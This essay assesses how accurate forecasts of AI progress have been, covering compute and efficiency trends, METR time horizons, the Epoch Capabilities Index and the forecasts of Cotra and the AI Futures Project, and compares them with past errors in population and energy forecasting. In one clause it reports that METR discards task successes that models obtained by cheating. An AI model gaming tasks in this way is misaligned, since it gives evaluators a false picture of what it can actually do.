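The length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer training accounts for around a third of scaling since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects the most advanced models to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. At present, with computing capacity growing 2.5 times a year, the largest run's share of that capacity needs to grow only about 1.4 times a year to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute (5/2.5/1.4). Once runs stop getting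 longer, the share must double every year to sustain that growth, and it cannot exceed 100 percent, a limit that also applied to the electricity share Starr extrapolated in the 1960s.

Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute, which has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world total. They still have some room to do so, but they may capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total production of AI compute. Keeping up the old pace would then require a much faster buildout, and AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

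Judging from Anthropic's expansion, money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle (Hutcheson 2026, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*). The company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. These figures cover all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. But if spending kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic would be spending $1 trillion a year in less than two and a half years, so the growth rate will have to fall fairly soon even if investors stay enthusiastic.

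It is harder to predict when physical limits will bind. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so forecasters have some warning: much of the capacity for 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. But chip production can change quickly. In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the specialised AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

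Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that AI progress until 2030 will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research. Because these limits are so close and so uncertain, the fivefold trend is a reasonable guide for a year or two but a poor one for a decade.

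### Efficiency and errors that cancel out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's model next year with about a sixth of the compute. The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Researchers cannot count efficiency directly, as they can count chips. They infer it by comparing what models can do with the compute that went into them. Effective compute has the same structure as energy use, which is economic output times energy intensity, so its log errors add up in the same way:

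log error in effective compute = log error in compute + log error in efficiency

EIA's errors in output and intensity offset each other for years and then began to compound. A compute forecast can fail in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that compute has grown threefold a year and efficiency tenfold, but an analyst believes they have grown fivefold and sixfold. Effective compute grows 30-fold a year in both cases, or 24.3 million-fold over five years, so checking the total would not reveal the analyst's mistake.

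Then one factor slows down. To be generous, let the analyst foresee this perfectly and enter the right new rate:

| Next three years | Analyst's projected growth | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor slows | 27,000-fold | 27,000-fold | none |
| Compute slows to twofold a year | 1,728-fold | 8,000-fold | 4.6 times too low |
| Efficiency slows to twofold a year | 1,000-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 times too high |

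The analyst gave compute too much credit for past progress, and so overestimates how much a chip shortage slows progress and underestimates the effect of a research slowdown. As a result, the forecast is about six months late in the second row and ten months early in the third.

The example treats the two factors as independent, which is probably too simple. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more at larger scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers, imagining a design that saves only about a tenth of the compute in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If developers stopped scaling up, they would also miss some efficiency gains.

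Developers also need compute to test their research ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute while keeping the same researchers would slow progress by about 27 percent.

It is dangerous to rely on errors in compute and efficiency to offset each other. Estimates of past compute and efficiency must multiply to the observed progress, so overestimating one means underestimating the other. But a future chip shortage that slowed compute growth would probably slow efficiency gains too, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it would then overestimate both.

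### Kaplan's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it and can rarely check their estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of the models used considerably fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

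This is a base error, like a wrong starting population, and it can be large. In a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to about a quarter of that. Assuming fewer chips roughly halved the estimate. Assuming that Anthropic had used 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic roughly halved it again, because the same chip performs about half as many operations in 16-bit. Outsiders can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when they know how much hardware a company used.

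The effect of this error on a forecast depends on whether the error has changed over time. If every estimate has always been four times too high, the growth rate is still right. If the forecaster also set the required level from those estimates, for example at "100 times the largest Claude model", the error cancels. But a level taken from elsewhere, such as a biological anchor, will seem four times closer than it is. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, the forecast date is then about five months too early. If growth slows to fourfold a year, the date is a year too early.

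An error that grows is more harmful. Suppose the estimates were right in 2020 but four times too high by 2026. Measured growth of fivefold a year would really have been about fourfold, and efficiency would have had to grow 7.5-fold a year instead of sixfold to produce the same progress. Anyone who fitted a model to the old estimates would, like the analyst in the table, have attributed too much of the progress to compute. Their forecasts would overestimate how much a chip shortage would slow progress and underestimate how much a slowdown in research would. This fits Kaplan's own view that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

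The true correction to the fivefold trend is probably smaller. Kaplan's statement covers one company, and McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The statement also refers only to "most" models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's trend covers the top models from all developers, and the largest run Epoch knew of was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure therefore casts more doubt on estimates of efficiency, which depend on knowing how much compute each model used, than on the growth of the very largest runs.

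Efficiency gains also matter for laws that use compute to decide which models to regulate. McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. With sixfold efficiency gains a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months, so the lower threshold would soon have the same problem.

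### From effective compute to capability

Even a correct figure for effective compute may not predict what a model can do. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text and measure its errors as "loss". They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan's data show how much this second stage can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

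More pretraining has not guaranteed a lead either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. If so, the forecaster's mistake would be ignoring algorithmic efficiency, which differs between companies as well as between years.

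The relationship between loss and capability can also change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. On a logarithmic scale, the loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers have not agreed on why. A forecaster who converted loss into capability at the old rate would have expected a much larger gain in capability in 2026 than was measured. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so part of the faster fall in loss may reflect better prediction of code rather than better models in general.

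## How have AI forecasts based on benchmark trends fared?

Benchmark forecasters have usually underestimated how capable the best models would be about a year later, though some badly overestimated it, mainly in 2025. Few of the forecasts that can be scored extended more than three years ahead, and only some included a range.

Forecasters who work from benchmarks don't need to know how much compute a company used or how pretraining loss turns into ability, because the trend already describes what models can do. But their forecasts depend on accurate measurement, and in 2026 the possible measurement errors were about as large as the forecast errors.

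### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task time horizon because benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. The set has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

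The model then attempts every task six times. METR removes successes that came from cheating and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025). A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (β) of about 0.8 and gives GPT-5 a 27 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve smooths over a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed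 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. In 2025 METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but the exponential fitted much better. METR does not use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

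As with estimates of training compute, if the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but their growth rate is right. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) tested this by varying how the human times enter the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At recent growth rates, that is a timing error of about four months.

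An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### The doubling time keeps getting shorter

METR has published three main estimates since March 2025:

| Published | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
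|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 | 3.3-fold |
| Early 2026 | about 4 | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 | 10-fold |

The seven-month estimate covers models released since 2019. The second figure covers models from 2024 onwards and uses a larger set of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR needed longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), for which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues changed the tasks again.

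Both the tasks and the models changed, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from the new tasks. But the acceleration was already visible with the old tasks. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

Those three rates make a simple test possible. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Taking a work week as 40 hours, this is what a forecaster would have predicted for that month by starting from GPT-5 and extending each rate for fifteen months:

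| Doubling time used | Predicted horizon (hours) | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 10.8 | −1.31 |
| 185 days | 13.3 | −1.10 |
| 135 days | 25.5 | −0.45 |

All three predictions are too low, by factors of 1.6 to 3.7. The longest record gave the worst forecast. In population and energy, a longer record often helps because it includes more kinds of disruption, but here it mostly added years of slower growth. The most recent rate did best, though it came from only about eight months of data and would have done worst in a period when growth slowed.

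### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, forecast how long the best AI model's 50 percent horizon would be by the end of the year. The best model METR had measured at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

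Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was already much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

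So far, the outcome, about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, is between the two forecasts. The January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 (a log error of −0.51), which is less than three months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5 (a log error of +0.92 or more).

Both forecasts were for the end of December, so the comparison is slightly early. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours by then. The January median would be too low by a factor of 2.2, and the March guess too high by a factor of 1.9. The outcome would also be above the January forecast's 80th percentile, though a well-calibrated forecaster should expect that one time in five.

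Much of the January error came from the choice of trend. Starting from five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours after 13 months, while a four-month doubling time gives about 48. Cotra knew that recent growth might be faster but chose a median much closer to the old seven-month trend. Demographers would call this assumption drag, though in January it was a reasonable response to a short and noisy run of data.

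Cotra's 60 percent range was also narrow for something so hard to measure. It spanned a factor of 2.7 for a model that did not exist yet. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6, a model it had already tested, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, the matching 60 percent interval would span a factor of about 3.0. To score well against METR's published figures, a forecaster has to allow for METR's measurement errors as well as for uncertainty about progress.

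Cotra explains that the measurement had become so uncertain because the set included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also estimated the human time for many of the long tasks rather than measuring it. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so nearly all of Cotra's January range was above what the tasks could reliably measure. The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates too.

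If METR's level is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon could be from about 17 to 92 hours. Cotra's January median would be somewhat too high if the true horizon were 17 hours, while the March guess would look very good if it were 92.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the ECI combines many benchmarks, it is less exposed than the time horizon to the faults of any one set of tasks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, assume that each model has a single capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*:

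score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if results from other models link those tests. The calculation does not use release dates or compute, but the capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). These units are from the original paper, and Epoch AI rescales them for the published index.

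Ho and colleagues ran a backtest in which they fitted a line to the best models released before September 2024, extended it for a year and compared it with what followed. The line was slightly too low, probably because companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

They chose that date as the worst case for a forecaster who did not see reasoning models coming. The line did fairly well even then, which is reassuring. But this tests the line only against an acceleration. The series contains no comparable slowdown, so nobody can test how much too high the line would be after one.

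A small error in capability units can also be a large one in time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

so the horizon multiplies by 7.6 a year when *C* rises by 0.55. That is a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's estimate from early 2026. The agreement is useful, although both measures cover many of the same models.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for a change in the capability trend and found one in April 2024. Before then, capability rose by 0.352 units a year, and afterwards it rose by 0.689 a year, 1.95 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old rate for one year after the break would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units. Using Ho and colleagues' conversion, that makes the forecast time horizon too short by a factor of about 3.5.

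The break is less certain than the two slopes suggest. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure still detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. METR's data also suggest faster growth from 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

The acceleration may not apply to every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models heavily with reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code without external tools, though the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

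Ho and colleagues also made a forecast that anyone will be able to check. Extending their trend line gives a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, and they note that a slowdown in compute growth or AI that speeds up AI research could break the trend.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In early 2025 some forecasters expected reinforcement learning to bring a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress "reasonably compelling" and thought such progress might mean an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so that scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5, a log error of +1.25. Growth had been only slightly faster than the historical rate. The best models had passed eight hours by February 2026, according to METR's figure for Opus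 4.6, about six months later than in the scenario.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated early progress. It predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score was still 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario came out. The prediction was only ten percentage points too high, but the score had risen about half as much as predicted, by 11 points instead of 21.

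Another reader, β-redex, compared GPT-5 with the scenario's faster-than-exponential line for 80 percent reliability. The line reached four hours at the end of 2025, and GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. Reaching four hours in the remaining time, under five months, would have required the horizon to double roughly every six weeks. At that year's actual pace, it would have reached a little under an hour.

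Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario is still far too fast, because it implies task lengths more than 100 times those AI handles in real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam compares the forecast with a different measure from METR's, and mainly objects to treating benchmark tasks as real work.

These misses show that AI forecasts are not always too cautious. Someone who looked only at August 2025 would have lowered the fast forecasts just before growth sped up, and looking only at February 2026 would have led them to raise the slow ones, as Cotra did, by what so far is too much. Kaack and colleagues found the same in energy, where EIA's past errors predicted the size of its next errors well but not their direction.

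### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts erred in the other direction. Its model simulates how AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. In August 2026, the group's members each ran the model with their own assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose assumptions were the most aggressive, gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

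Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80 percent of a doubling in logs is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the other members' versions had given it even less.

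The group then used several methods to estimate a new date. In one, they ran the old model but kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up in November matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of research skill, staff productivity and the share of work that AI does gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

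Conditioning a forecast on a result that was very unlikely under the model is risky. The simulated futures that match the result are extreme cases, where the model's assumptions may fit badly, and the forecast can depend heavily on which other conditions the forecaster includes. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

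The outcome they scored against is also much less certain than a census count or an electricity bill. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall acceleration. At 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2, which was the group's own figure for May. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow this range.

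If METR's central estimate is right, the outcome fell well outside the August forecast's range very soon after the forecast was made. If the true value is near the bottom of METR's range, the August forecast may have been fine and the November revision an overreaction. The agreement between the new methods doesn't settle which is right, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

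### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are useful because organisers fix the questions in advance and score every answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9 percent. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent, but the actual score was 50.3 percent, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

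Steinhardt reviewed the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Progress on MMLU was also faster than expected, with models scoring 67.5 percent against a forecast of 57.1. They scored slightly above the forecast on a video recognition benchmark, and below it only on a test of recognising deliberately altered images. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

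Percentage points exaggerate the error in the MATH forecast. The forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points, and the actual gain was 43.4, more than seven times as much. But scores near zero barely move when a model improves, because they lie on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, where equal steps mean equal gains in capability, the actual gain was about four times the forecast, which is still a very large error for a forecast made less than a year ahead.

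In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

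The same people also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3 percent event happen. The experts forecast the Olympiad result better than the superforecasters did, but they were wrong in the same direction.

### Direction, size and coverage

Five forecasts of the 50 percent time horizon can be scored on the same scale. Two are the mechanical extrapolations from GPT-5, which may not have been anyone's forecast at the time.

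| Forecast | Predicted (hours) | Measured (hours) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 | 2.3 | +1.25 |
| 210-day doubling, to November 2026 | 10.8 | 40 | −1.31 |
| 135-day doubling, to November 2026 | 25.5 | 40 | −0.45 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 | 40 | −0.51 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 | 40 | over +0.92 |

The AI forecasts had an average absolute error of about 0.9, or a factor of 2.4, with almost no bias. EIA's oil price forecasts had errors of a similar size (a standard deviation of 0.865), but at a lead time of ten years, compared with fifteen months or less for the AI forecasts. Measured in time, the AI forecasts were off by only months, because the quantity being forecast grows so quickly.

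The near-zero bias means very little. Four of the five rows use the same measured value of 40 hours, so if METR has that number wrong, all four errors shift in the same direction. The forecasts that do not fit on this scale were mostly too low, including the ECI backtest, the AI Futures Project's August forecast and both tournaments. The main exception was the SWE-bench milestone.

Only two of these forecasts gave ranges that can be checked, which is far too few to estimate how often AI forecasters' intervals contain the outcome, even if the outcomes were certain. The outcome fell on the upper edge of Cotra's 60 percent range, and the apparent outcome was above the 96th percentile of the AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution. The mechanical extrapolations and the scenarios gave no ranges.

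Evidence from outside the tournaments is also subject to selection bias. Cotra and the AI Futures Project wrote about these forecasts because events had surprised them. Forecasters have less reason to write about a prediction that is going well, so a collection of such posts will make the forecasts look worse than they are.

A single development can make many forecasts wrong at once, so there are fewer independent cases than forecasts. By one reasonable count, there have been four such developments since 2021: language models suddenly got better at mathematics in 2022, reasoning models arrived in late 2024, the jump that some people expected in 2025 did not come, and growth sped up again in 2026. Three of the four made forecasts look too slow. If forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, at least three out of four would be too slow about 31 percent of the time, so this is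 weak evidence that the next forecasts will also be too slow.

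## Is it safer to extend a trend or to expect it to level off?

Over a few years, extending the trend has usually been the safer choice. Over decades, neither approach is safe, and forecasters have made large errors with both. If a quantity has been doubling every year, a forecast that wrongly expects growth to stop will be too low by a factor of 32 after five years, and one that wrongly expects growth to continue will be too high by the same factor. The safer choice therefore depends on how likely the trend is to break during the forecast period and whether anyone knows what would break it.

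### Levelling expected too early

In 2019 the UN projected that South Korea's fertility would be about 1.1 births per woman in the early 2020s. The rate in 2023 was 0.72, so the projection was about 50 percent too high after four years. Fertility rose to 0.75 in 2024, still about a third below the UN's projection.

Demographers had sensible reasons to expect falling birth rates to stop falling. A population that stays below replacement fertility shrinks indefinitely unless migrants make up the difference, so replacement level seemed a natural endpoint. The yearly birth rate also drops temporarily when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have just as many. But neither argument shows when or at what level the decline will stop.

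Scott Alexander collected several cases of this kind in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens. Alexander accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but considers it nearly useless for judging when a given one will flatten. In his fertility example, birth rates keep falling steadily while each new UN projection shows them leveling off. He notes that the decline may have ended in South Korea but was continuing in Colombia and Chile.

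Experts have also set limits on life expectancy that proved too low. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years without some radical innovation. Women's life expectancy in New Zealand was already higher. Dublin had estimated how far death rates at each age could fall with the medicine of the day, so his limit did not account for future medical discoveries.

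*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, found that such ceilings had been broken, on average, five years after publication. It also found that women's life expectancy in whichever country led the world that year had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. The UN made a milder version of Dublin's mistake in Europe, where it underestimated gains in life expectancy, especially for women, according to Our World in Data.

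Extending Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line has since led to the opposite error, a forecast that is too high. For 2024, the line implies a record female life expectancy of about 90 years, but life expectancy for Japanese women was about 87. The line had held for 160 years, and progress slowed soon after they published it.

The largest of these errors concerned solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030 in its *World Energy Outlook*. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The projection implied average growth of about 12 percent a year, but capacity actually grew about 40 percent a year up to 2016.

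Part of the reason was that the IEA, like EIA, assumed in its reference scenario that governments would not adopt new policies, and in 2009 solar power depended heavily on subsidies. Solar panels also became cheaper much faster than the agency assumed, which created new buyers even where subsidies fell. Astral Codex Ten cites charts by the researcher Auke Hoekstra of successive outlooks, in which the agency repeatedly expected yearly installations to level off just after a year of strong growth. Like EIA, the IEA does not present its scenarios as forecasts.

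Assuming that a trend will level off has worked better when forecasters could measure how much room was left for growth. The Californian planners who expected electricity demand to slow in the late 1970s had counted the households that already had air conditioning. The UN had no such count for births, and Dublin had none for medical discoveries.

### American births before and after the baby boom

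American demographers made two large errors in opposite directions within 30 years. By the mid-1930s fertility in the United States had been falling for more than a century and was close to replacement level. In 1938 a government committee published projections that assumed fertility would stay low. The medium projection for 1980 was fewer than 160 million people, about 30 percent below the 226.5 million counted in that year's census.

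The main reason was the baby boom, which took fertility to about 3.7 births per woman in 1957. By the 1960s births had been high for 20 years, and Census Bureau demographers assumed in most of their projections that births would stay fairly high. Their 1967 projections ranged from about 280 million to about 360 million people in 2000. The actual figure was 281 million, at the bottom of the range, because fertility had dropped to about 1.7 by 1976. *Demographic Headwinds* (Kearney and Pardue, 2026) describes the country as now in a sustained decline in its birth rate.

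Each time, forecasters had treated the recent past as normal. In 1967, a forecaster who had learned from the error in the 1938 projection would have assumed more births and been even further off. Expecting fertility to level off would not have helped much either, because it reversed direction. Arguments about whether a trend will continue or flatten often leave out the possibility that it will reverse.

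### Von Foerster's curve

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a curve in *Science* that sent world population to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. With the values that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports, the formula is

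population in year *t* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

An exponential has a constant growth rate. On von Foerster's curve the growth rate rises with the population itself. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes the rule, with the exponent rounded to 1, as

d*N*/d*t* = *N*² / *C*

where *N* is the population and *C* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *N* gives a yearly growth rate of *N*/*C*, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. The solution is a hyperbola, *N* = *C* / (*t*ₛ − *t*), which becomes infinite in the year *t*ₛ.

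A population on this curve always doubles in half the time that remains before *t*ₛ. In 1960 the doubling time was about 33 years. It should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would produce better technology, which would allow it to grow even faster. The fit seemed to support this, with a typical deviation of about 7 percent. The date also seemed stable, because von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years using the data of his time. They put their uncertainty at 5.5 years either way, and chose the exact day because it was a Friday the thirteenth and von Foerster's birthday, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper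 Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a news report from *Science*.

Demographers were unimpressed. They pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong about that, as the formula's results show:

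| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error (%) | Yearly growth on the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237 | 14.4 |

For three decades the population was larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway between the curve's publication and its predicted doomsday.

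People who have studied the curve disagree about when it failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the divergence to the late 1970s, Shendruk to the 1990s, and Yakovenko, using a curve refitted to newer data, to the years after 2000. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they look at the growth rate or the total population. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s, and by 1980 keeping pace with the curve required 2.1 percent. From then on growth was too slow, but the population was still above the curve and took more than a decade to fall below it. Someone who watched only the total would have noticed the break some 15 years later than someone who watched the growth rate. For AI, that is a reason to watch the doubling time as well as the latest record.

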